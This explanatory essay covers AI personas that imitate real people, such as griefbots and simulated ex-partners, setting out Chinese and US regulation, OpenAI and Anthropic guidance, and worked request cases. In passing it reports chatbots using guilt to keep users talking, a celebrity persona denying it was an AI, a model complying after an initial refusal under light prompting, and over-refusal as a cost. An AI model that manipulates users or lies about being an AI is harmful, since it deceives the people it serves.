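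That definition of a humanlike service clearly covers a commercial griefbot or AI ex, but it also covers an invented boyfriend. The measures have no separate category for imitations of real people and don't specifically require the imitated person's consent. A general clause bans content that infringes other people's lawful rights, so someone who discovers such an imitation has to rely on the Civil Code and on rulings such as the one against the bookkeeping app.

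The measures are strictest about children. A provider must not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, relative or other intimate relationship, and it needs a parent's consent before offering any other humanlike service to a child under 14. In Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's story, Anna trains a griefbot for her eight-year-old son before she dies. The measures would rule this out, and they make no exception for a parent who wants it.

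Adults can still have virtual partners and relatives, but providers mustn't flatter them so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Providers also mustn't make replacing human contact a goal of the service. A complete Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) shows two separate duties that some summaries combine. When a user seems too dependent, the provider must display a prominent reminder that the replies come from an AI. The provider must also give all users a reminder about the time every two hours of continuous use, whether or not they seem dependent.

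When a user asks to leave, the service must let them do so at once and can't prolong the conversation to stop them. A persona of an ex, for example, couldn't beg for five more minutes when the user says she is logging off. In Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan cites research in which chatbots used guilt to prolong a conversation after users tried to end it. Providers must also let users copy and delete their chat histories and, if possible, warn them before closing a service.

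The duty to prevent dependence is hard to apply. A widow who talks to an AI companion for two hours may be avoiding everyone she knows, or she may be marking her wedding anniversary. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) notes that emotional dependence isn't a separate category in the safety assessments that providers must file, although preventing it is a main purpose of the rules. Xin considers the boundary between protecting users and respecting their autonomy an open problem.

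### The missing ban for elderly users

The draft, which the regulator published in December 2025, was stricter on griefbots than the final version. It would have banned services that simulated an elderly user's relatives or "specific related persons". The final article on elderly users, as City-Yuwa translates it, has no such ban. It requires providers to guide elderly people towards healthy use, display the risks prominently and respond to requests for help. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), which goes through the final text article by article, lists the same duties and no ban.

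The regulator doesn't seem to have explained the change. In the draft, the ban came straight after a duty to tell an elderly user's emergency contact about threats to the user's life or property, so one aim may have been to prevent fraud, such as an imitation of a grandson asking for money. But the ban would also have stopped an elderly widow from talking to an imitation of her late husband, even if she had set it up herself and understood what it was. Older people are the most likely to have lost a spouse, and the draft would have denied them a service that younger adults could still use.

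Both versions encourage companies to develop AI companions for elderly people. The draft would have let a company offer a lonely widower an artificial friend, but not one that talked like his late wife, while the final version allows both.

### The closures of July 2026

The measures still allow companions for adults, but the companies that run China's largest AI assistants withdrew theirs. Tencent removed the companion feature from Yuanbao on 30 June. In early July, ByteDance and Alibaba told users in the Doubao and Qwen apps that they would remove the personas people had made, as Quartz (2026) reported, and both did so on 15 July. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, though only some of them had made companions.

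Just Security puts the notice period at ten days. According to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, Qwen ended its companion service immediately, while Doubao gave users three months to move their data to Maoxiang, a companion app that ByteDance also owns, before permanently deleting the data on 15 October.

Some of the personas that disappeared imitated dead relatives or partners. On the social platform Rednote, people mourned companions they had trained for years to talk like someone who had died. They may have felt the loss differently from users like Li Linlin, whose AI boyfriend didn't imitate a dead person. No one appears to have counted how many of the lost personas imitated the dead.

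Users also protested, though some parents were relieved. *'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026) reports that some users uninstalled the apps and others uploaded their old chats to rival services, hoping to revive a companion. A social media campaign urged people to phone the authorities and the companies. Many suspected that the government wanted to raise the birth rate. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu who wasn't particularly attached to AI, told Fu that the authorities ban any app that absorbs women so much that they don't have children. The regulators gave other reasons, and the suspicion doesn't explain why companions for adults remain legal.

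ByteDance and Alibaba went further than the law required by removing the personas. The maximum fine of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) is too small to explain this, and is slightly less than the bookkeeping app had to pay one celebrity. But regulators can also order a service to close, and app stores have to check a companion app's filings before they list it. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users has much more to lose from closure or exclusion from app stores than from a fine. If it kept the personas, it would also have to identify every minor who might try to create an AI boyfriend. Without them, the companies could argue that their products were ordinary assistants outside the scope of the measures.

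That argument has gaps. Most of the griefbot users Li and Lan interviewed had used a general-purpose assistant, and some could do so again by pasting a description into a normal chat. Just Security calls this the harder case because a writing assistant can become a confidant even if no one designed it as one. The text doesn't make clear whether a company "provides" a griefbot when its assistant merely follows such a description.

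Companion apps stayed open. Several reported an influx of people from Doubao and Qwen, then began asking for identity documents. Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the measures took effect, said the app "may" require age checks, according to Just Security. A *Beijing Daily* investigation found that the app's mode for minors offered only four characters: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a tutor in classical Chinese and a homework helper. A child who registered with an adult's phone number could avoid these protections.

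The closures therefore don't show that the law has reduced dependence. Some users lost a companion they relied on, while others moved to apps built entirely around companionship. In Xinhua's report on the new rules (2026), the legal scholar Chen Liang predicted that the rules would push companies away from making the most immersive product and towards healthier ones with limits. Only the way companies redesign the remaining companions could show whether that prediction is right.

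Latham & Watkins think the measures are unlikely to reach providers outside China, because the text doesn't mention them, whereas China's broader rules on generative AI do. A persona that someone builds and uses only at home probably isn't a service to the public, so the measures may not cover it. The woman who imitated her ex with an open-source tool may therefore have kept that persona, although a daughter who used Doubao lost her persona of her father.

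### A draft rule on consent

A second Chinese regulation would give imitated people more protection. On 3 April 2026, a week before it issued the Interim Measures, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on "digital virtual humans" that would require anyone modelling a digital human on a particular person's face or voice to get that person's consent. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, the consent must be separate, so it couldn't be part of a general agreement to an app's terms, and the draft also covers what happens if the person withdraws it.

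The duties would apply to individuals as well as companies. The legal scholar Chen Bing (2026) wrote in the business newspaper Yicai that the draft divides responsibility among technology suppliers, service providers, users and the platforms that spread the content. In his summary, whoever actually controls the digital human bears the final responsibility. A fan who published a talking copy of a singer couldn't easily blame the app's provider, which would still have its own duties, such as warning the fan, restricting features or deleting the copy.

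Like many laws elsewhere, though, the draft focuses on appearance. It defines a digital virtual human as a virtual image that simulates human appearance and has traits such as a voice, behaviour or personality. Biometric Update's *China’s draft rules on AI ‘virtual humans’ target biometric deepfakes* treats this as covering the personas of ordinary chatbots, but a text-only persona doesn't seem to fit the definition CTILS quotes. The draft probably wouldn't help the ex whose messages went into ex.skill unless his former girlfriend added an avatar.

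The draft would also prohibit virtual relatives and partners for minors, as the Interim Measures already do. It would require a prominent "digital human" label. The fines would be the same. CTILS criticises the draft for placing similar burdens on giant and small platforms, and for not making clear how its emergency suspensions fit with the Civil Code's system of forwarding complaints.

Public comments on the draft closed on 6 May. *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), from the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, listed the draft as still under consideration after that date. Chen was urging the government to finish it in August, and no final version appears to have come out since.

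### American companion laws

American states regulate companions more narrowly. California's SB 243, signed in 2025, requires an operator to disclose that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. The operator must also have a procedure to prevent the chatbot from encouraging suicide or self-harm. Every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break, and it must protect them from sexually explicit material. New York's law also requires companions to remind users that they aren't human, and requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service.

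Oregon and Washington have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. They restrict tactics that keep minors hooked, such as reward loops and messages in which the companion acts as if the user were abandoning it. These laws come closer to China's concern with dependence, but the restrictions don't cover adults. Under them, an operator would risk legal action if its persona of an ex told a 17-year-old in Seattle "please don't leave me again", but not if it said the same to a 30-year-old.

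| Rules | Status | Main protection for users | Does the imitated person have to consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | In force since July 2026 | No virtual partners or relatives for minors; limits on dependence for everyone | No specific rule |
| China's draft on digital virtual humans | Not final | Labels; no virtual partners or relatives for minors | Yes, for a digital human with their face or voice |
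| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure, suicide prevention, extra rules for minors | No |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Disclosure and suicide prevention | No |
| Oregon's and Washington's laws | From January 2027 | Prevention of self-harm; limits on manipulating minors | No |

Disclosing that a persona is an AI helps users who might mistake it for the real person. It would help users of the Patrick Mahomes persona that denied being an AI, for example. But it doesn't help Mahomes much, since a persona labeled as AI can still offer a child cannabis in his name. He would have to rely on the right of publicity or the platform's own rules.

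Xin (2026) compares the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws. She argues that the American laws are based on the assumption that adults can decide for themselves how close to get to an AI, and intervene mainly to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide, while China's approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their real relationships. The contrast is fair to the laws she compares, but it leaves out American lawsuits. A bereaved parent such as Megan Garcia can seek damages, and fear of such claims can also change what companies offer.

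China requires companies to assess a companion service before launch, whereas American authorities mostly act afterwards. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested their companions and limited harm to children. Nearly a year later, Just Security noted that the inquiry hadn't led to a rule, a settlement or any enforcement. The inquiry's questions concern the people who use companions, and none covers how a company treats someone who finds a copy of themselves on its platform.

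## How an AI model should answer a request to imitate someone

Laws and platform rules mostly deal with personas that already exist. A language model can act earlier, when someone asks it to speak as an ex-partner or a dead parent, but it has very little information on which to base its answer.

### What the model can and can't check

The model receives the request, any messages or description the user supplies, and sometimes notes from earlier chats. It can't verify whether the imitated person agreed, whether a user's mother has died, or what the user plans to do with the replies. It can ask about these things, but the user might lie.

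The material a user provides may contain clues about whether the person would object to being imitated. If an uploaded chat log ends with a man asking his ex-girlfriend not to contact him, followed by forty messages from her, he almost certainly wouldn't want her to have an AI companion that imitates him. A description she typed from memory might leave out his request.

The model has even less information when it runs inside another company's app. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that its models can't tell in that setting whether the user and the app's developer are different people. An instruction to play Sam, a sarcastic 24-year-old from Leeds, could come from a novelist testing dialogue or from a site where thousands of strangers will talk to a copy of a real Sam.

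*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, suggests that a model handle this uncertainty by imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the reply that works best across all of them.

An AI model could decide whether to imitate someone by considering everyone who might send the same request. Suppose that helping an honest user does an amount of good B, helping a malicious one does an amount of harm H, and a share p of the senders are malicious. Helping all of them does more good than harm if p is below B/(B + H). If the harm is twice the benefit, the model should help unless more than a third of senders are malicious. If the harm is fifty times the benefit, the limit falls to about 2%.

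Nobody knows the real values to put in the formula, and the benefits and harms fall on different people. Under the formula, small comforts to fifty users can outweigh a serious wrong to one person who gained nothing, which many people would reject. But it does explain why a model might help someone rehearse an apology but not publish a chatbot of a classmate, even if equally many people lie when making each request.

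### OpenAI's guidance

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from developers who build apps on its models, then instructions from users. Default guidelines come last, and users can override them without saying so. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. A request to talk like a gruff father presumably overrides the usual cheerful tone.

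This ranking does not include the imitated person. Under the 2025 version, text in an uploaded file has no authority over the model unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. If an ex wrote "don't show these to anyone" in the uploaded messages, the model doesn't have to obey him, but it can treat the request as evidence of what he would mind.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because that would leave OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason to let users make choices that affect only themselves, but a weaker one when the choice affects an ex who isn't in the conversation.

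OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 may give absent people slightly more protection. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected" and following relevant social norms. Those affected plausibly include an ex whose messages are used to create a persona.

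In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the description of the highest-ranking rules now puts more emphasis on preventing models from exposing private personal information. He considers the new spec similar to the old one overall, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A persona of an ex is a hard case because following the user's intent favours making it, while care for the ex counts against it.

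The revision also affects how a model might respond to the risk of dependence. Under it, the model should consider how users might react to consequences they have overlooked or to a chance to think again, as when someone might regret sending an angry email. But the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what users would eventually decide as their actual decision. For an AI ex, this suggests telling the user that nightly conversations could make the break-up harder, then letting her choose. The 2025 version also discouraged replies that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

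OpenAI's rules for teenagers are much stricter. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that ChatGPT shouldn't use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence, call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings. These protections apply automatically if users give an age from 13 to 17 or OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Taken literally, the rule about feelings would stop ChatGPT from telling a 15-year-old "I love you" while playing her late mother.

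### Anthropic's guidance

Anthropic's constitution relies more on the model's judgement. Under it, role-play that a user has set up doesn't count as lying. But Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who "sincerely wants to know", even while playing another AI character.

A woman who has asked for a farewell scene with her dead mother and types "Mum, is it really you?" may be playing her part, or she may have lost track of the pretence. If the model can't tell whether she is asking sincerely, it should leave the role and answer plainly, because interrupting a game does less harm than confirming a grieving person's false belief.

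The constitution lets Claude provide emotional support while helping the person find support elsewhere too. It also describes the risks of being unhelpful or overly cautious as "just as real to us" as those of being harmful or dishonest, in a passage quoted in *Claude's Constitution*, a summary of the document. Anthropic's usage policy protects people's identity rights, so when a user asks Claude to imitate an ex, protecting the ex's rights could conflict with avoiding too much caution.

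OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. A model can also refuse at first and then comply after light prompting, as Meta's Muse did with the performer Vanniall.

A good test of current models would try each request in several wordings and continue after the first refusal. It should also count unnecessary refusals, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

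### The possible answers

The companies' general values are consistent with at least six kinds of answer. Neither company has a settled policy for choosing between them for a particular request, so the choice is open to argument.

| Answer | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play for as long as the user wants | The user's freedom to decide what helps | The imitated person has no protection, and the user may come to depend on the persona |
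| A short role-play with an agreed end | Most of the value of practising a conversation or saying goodbye | The person still hasn't agreed, and the user can start again tomorrow |
| Third-person mode | The model doesn't make new statements in the person's own voice | The conversation may feel distant, and the user may ignore the difference |
| A fictional character with changed details | The person's name, reputation and secrets | The user can't practise with, or say goodbye to, that particular person |
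| Help with an unsent letter | The user can say everything without the model imitating anyone | Nobody replies |
| Refusal | The imitated person, at least from this model | The model also blocks harmless uses, and the user may choose a tool with no safeguards |

A short role-play needs a limit that the model can enforce. A general assistant could set a maximum number of turns before the role-play starts, as the break-up chatbot overit does. But if the assistant keeps no memory between chats, it won't detect that a user has already had "one last conversation" many times.

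Mourners often talk to a third-person narrator as if it were the dead person. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, the man who asked his grandfather's narrator for advice briefly adjusted when it answered in the third person, writing "That sounds like him", but he and others kept slipping back into talking to the dead person directly. A model therefore can't rely on third-person mode to keep users at a distance. The mode may still protect the dead person a little, because "he would probably have forgiven you" is openly a guess, while "I forgive you" is a new statement in his name.

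Spitale and Germani compare talking to a griefbot with writing letters to the dead, which many mourners find healing. A model can help with such a letter, but it shouldn't do all the writing. Kozlovski and Makhortykh describe a 2024 Google advertisement in which a father asked the company's chatbot to help his daughter write a fan letter to an Olympic hurdler. Google withdrew it after viewers objected that a fan letter should be personal. A letter to a late mother should be personal too, so the model would help more by asking what the mourner never got to say to her than by producing polished paragraphs about loss.

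### Facts that should change the answer

The risk changes most when other people will meet the persona, because the user can then no longer control what happens. A request for a greeting to visitors or a description to paste into a companion site suggests that the persona won't stay private.

Sexual content is a strong reason to decline when the imitated person is real and identifiable. Benn's argument about sexual images implies that this person has grounds for complaint even if nobody else sees the result. A model can't obtain their consent, and the user loses little if it refuses, because it can play an invented character instead.

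If the person is alive, the user can usually ask permission. If the person is dead, any wishes they left and their relatives' feelings matter more. The person being identifiable doesn't by itself determine how the model should answer, because satire depends on an identifiable target and a private rehearsal rarely exposes anyone.

The amount of private data should match the purpose. A user who wants to practise asking for a borrowed car back needs to provide only two or three sentences about how the other person argues, whereas a lasting companion might use six years of messages, including secrets about that person's family. If a user uploads far more than the task needs, the model can offer to work from a short description instead.

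Longer imitations are riskier because dependence has more time to develop. "Can we practise this once?" is a very different request from "Be him from now on and never break character." The user's state can also change the answer. Tears are normal when someone says goodbye to a parent and aren't a reason to stop. The model should be more cautious if the user shows signs of brooding, and a user who asks a persona where her ex parks or when his new girlfriend is away may be a danger to the real man. At any mention of suicide, the model should stop the imitation and offer crisis support in its own voice.

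### Rehearsing a hard talk with an ex-partner

A man has to tell his former wife that he wants to change the children's holiday arrangements. He asks the model to play her and to get annoyed.

If a man asks a model to play a woman he knows so that he can practise a conversation with her, the model should agree. He will have the conversation anyway, and practice might make it easier for both of them. The model needs only a brief account of what she cares about, so he doesn't have to share their old messages. Language models tend to give in too easily when playing a role, so the model shouldn't concede when his argument is poor. It should also play her in more than one way, perhaps angry in one attempt and hurt in another. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested predicted individuals poorly, so he shouldn't prepare for only one reaction.

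After the role-play, the model can discuss which of the user's sentences sounded like accusations. It shouldn't tell him what the woman it imitated secretly thinks, because it has no information about that.

Some details would change this answer. If she has told him to communicate only through a lawyer, the model should help him write to the lawyer. If a user describes a violent ex, an unexpected tender apology could do harm, as the Closure chatbot's first messages might have done. Spitale and Germani warn that an abuse survivor who comes across an AI version of their abuser could be traumatised again. The model could instead offer to play a police officer taking a statement. If the survivor still wants to practise confronting the abuser, they should choose how harsh the character is and when to stop.

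### A permanent ex-partner from uploaded chats

A woman uploads six years of messages and asks the model to be her former boyfriend permanently. He doesn't know about it.

She has a reasonable case. Only she will see the persona, no one has shown that talking to one makes break-ups worse, and she could use ex.skill with a model on her own computer. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's revised guidance as warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Refusing purely for her own good would be hard to reconcile with that guidance.

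His interests are a better reason to decline. People disagree about whether a private persona wrongs him, but he has had no say in it. A sensible default would be to turn down the permanent companion and offer something smaller, such as a single conversation based on her description of him or help with a letter she won't send.

The model could also help her look back at the relationship by asking what she misses most and what she would want to be different next time. That might give her a more realistic view of him without the model imitating him.

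If a user has already talked to the persona for a year, the model could offer a last conversation to say goodbye instead of refusing abruptly. But the persona shouldn't beg the user to stay or promise that the real person will return.

### One goodbye to a late mother

A woman whose mother died three years ago asks the model to speak just once as her mother, so she can apologise for not reaching the hospital in time.

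The case for agreeing is strong. The conversation is private and short, has a clear purpose, and has no sexual or commercial element. The model can't verify the death, but it hardly needs to, because one tender conversation on her daughter's phone would be unlikely to harm the mother if she were alive. The answer would be different if the mother had said she didn't want anyone to imitate her with AI.

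*Designing Conversations with the Dead* describes useful precautions. Before each session, the researchers asked participants whether they felt ready and told them they could stop. A facilitator stayed on camera throughout, and participants received information about counselling. A chatbot can't watch someone's face, but it can ask how the daughter is feeling and agree with her on how the conversation will end.

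A woman might ask a model to imitate her mother so she can apologize to her. The model should use only the details she supplies, so that it doesn't leave her with invented memories. If she asks about something she hasn't described, it can ask what she remembers. Withholding forgiveness could be cruel, but the model has no authority to forgive her on her mother's behalf. It could ask beforehand whether she wants to hear forgiveness, so that she knows the words are partly her own.

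If a woman asks the model to play her dead mother and then asks whether to sell the family house, the model should leave the role. Spitale and Germani warn about people making life decisions because "my AI mom said so". If her mother died last week, the model might suggest writing her a letter first, since there is very little evidence about griefbots in the first weeks of grief. If she comes back the next evening for another goodbye, the model could ask what felt unfinished before agreeing to repeat the scene, since participants in the Colorado study worried most about contact that never ended.

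Under OpenAI's rules on feelings and dependence, ChatGPT should answer a 15-year-old differently. It could help her write to her mother or talk about what her mother was like, and encourage her to involve an adult she trusts.

### A romantic persona of a named singer

An adult fan asks a model to be a famous living singer who has fallen in love with him.

If a fan asks a model to play a real singer as his girlfriend, the model should decline and offer an invented singer instead. The real singer is identifiable and hasn't agreed, and she is unlikely to learn about a private chat. The fan's strongest argument is that he knows it is fiction and shares it with nobody, but he doesn't need her in particular to enjoy a romantic story.

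A model asked to play a real singer needs to change more than the name. Kozlovski and Makhortykh recall that in 2024 Scarlett Johansson declined OpenAI's request to clone her voice, and a public row followed when ChatGPT's Sky voice still resembled hers. They ask how similar an imitation must be before it needs the person's consent. For a text character, a useful check is whether a fan would recognise the singer from the transcript. The model can keep the stage life and the teasing humour but needs to give the character a different history.

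The same fan could reasonably ask for a comic sketch in which the singer calls her cat to apologise for missing its birthday because of a concert. The sketch makes fun of her public image. It doesn't give him a simulated relationship with her, which was the problem with the romantic persona, so a model shouldn't refuse the request just because it contains a famous name.

If the fan appears to be under 18, OpenAI's rules against romantic language with teenagers prohibit even the invented girlfriend. ChatGPT could still talk about the music or help with a story about going on tour.

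### A public persona of a classmate

A student asks for a chatbot that imitates Emma, a girl in her class, so that everyone at school can talk to it. The student wants it to copy Emma's jokes and be "a bit obsessed" with a boy in another class.

The model should refuse. Emma is a private person and probably a minor, other people will talk to the persona, and the detail about the boy could humiliate her. If the student thinks Emma will find it funny, she can ask Emma. Even a kind version would let classmates make the persona say things as Emma, then share screenshots without the label.

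The model can offer something that isn't based on Emma, such as an invented pupil who answers questions about the school play. If Emma wants a chatbot of herself for a project, she could write its answers with a teacher's help and decide who can use it.

The student might get round this by leaving out the name and asking for a description of "a bubbly girl who loves volleyball and has a secret crush". Nothing in that request would show that the girl is real. If the student later adds the school, the surname or a photograph, the model should stop and reconsider the whole request and anything it has already written.

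### Would a strict rule be better?

The simplest rule would prohibit a model from speaking as any real person unless the company has verified that person's consent. It would better protect people, such as an ex-partner, who aren't there to object when the user explains and pleads. It would also be easier to test than case-by-case judgement, and harder for users to get around by rephrasing the request or changing their story.

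Requiring consent from the person being imitated would in practice be close to a total ban, because a model can't verify consent inside a chat. It would block most political satire, since few politicians would authorise a chatbot that made fun of them. It would also stop a man from rehearsing a conversation with his former wife, although he needs only a few minutes of practice.

Teaching would also suffer if models refused such requests. Kozlovski and Makhortykh describe DigiDan, a model that imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett in text. Researchers used it to test whether experts on Dennett's work could distinguish its output from his own writing. A student could use a similar model to practise raising objections to a philosopher's theory and learn from the replies. The student might later quote an invented reply as the philosopher's own, so the model should keep to published views and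 mark its guesses, but refusing to play the philosopher would be excessive.

A company could instead require every griefbot to meet the conditions Spitale and Germani propose for an acceptable digital ghost. These include the person's own wish, care by the family or estate, the user's consent, limited use of data, clear disclosure, restricted purposes and access, and very little freedom for the ghost to act by itself. An assistant can disclose that it is an AI and keep a conversation short, but it can't verify what a dead mother wanted or put her estate in charge of a single chat. The conditions make sense for a company selling a permanent griefbot, but requiring them for one farewell would deny the daughter something that might comfort her and seems unlikely to harm anyone else.

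A strict rule won't stop users who are willing to install an open model, as defenders of a lenient rule can point out, but it can still affect the many people who try whatever their usual assistant makes easy. If that assistant agrees to imitate an ex permanently after one request, people who would never have installed ex.skill may end up with a simulated ex. The company is also responsible for what its own model writes, even if another company's model would write the same thing.

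Leniency works best when nearly all the consequences fall on the user, which isn't true for Emma, who could lose friends over something a chatbot invented and never learn why. Companies could therefore set firm limits on sexual personas of identifiable people, public personas of private individuals, and imitations meant to deceive someone else, while leaving more room for judgement with private rehearsals, satire and farewells.

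The model will still sometimes mistake a novelist's character for a real classmate, or a real classmate for a fictional character. The second mistake is harder to correct, because the novelist can explain the misunderstanding but the classmate never sees the conversation. So when a persona is meant for other people and the model can't tell whether it imitates a real private person, the model should ask, and decline if the answer leaves serious doubt.
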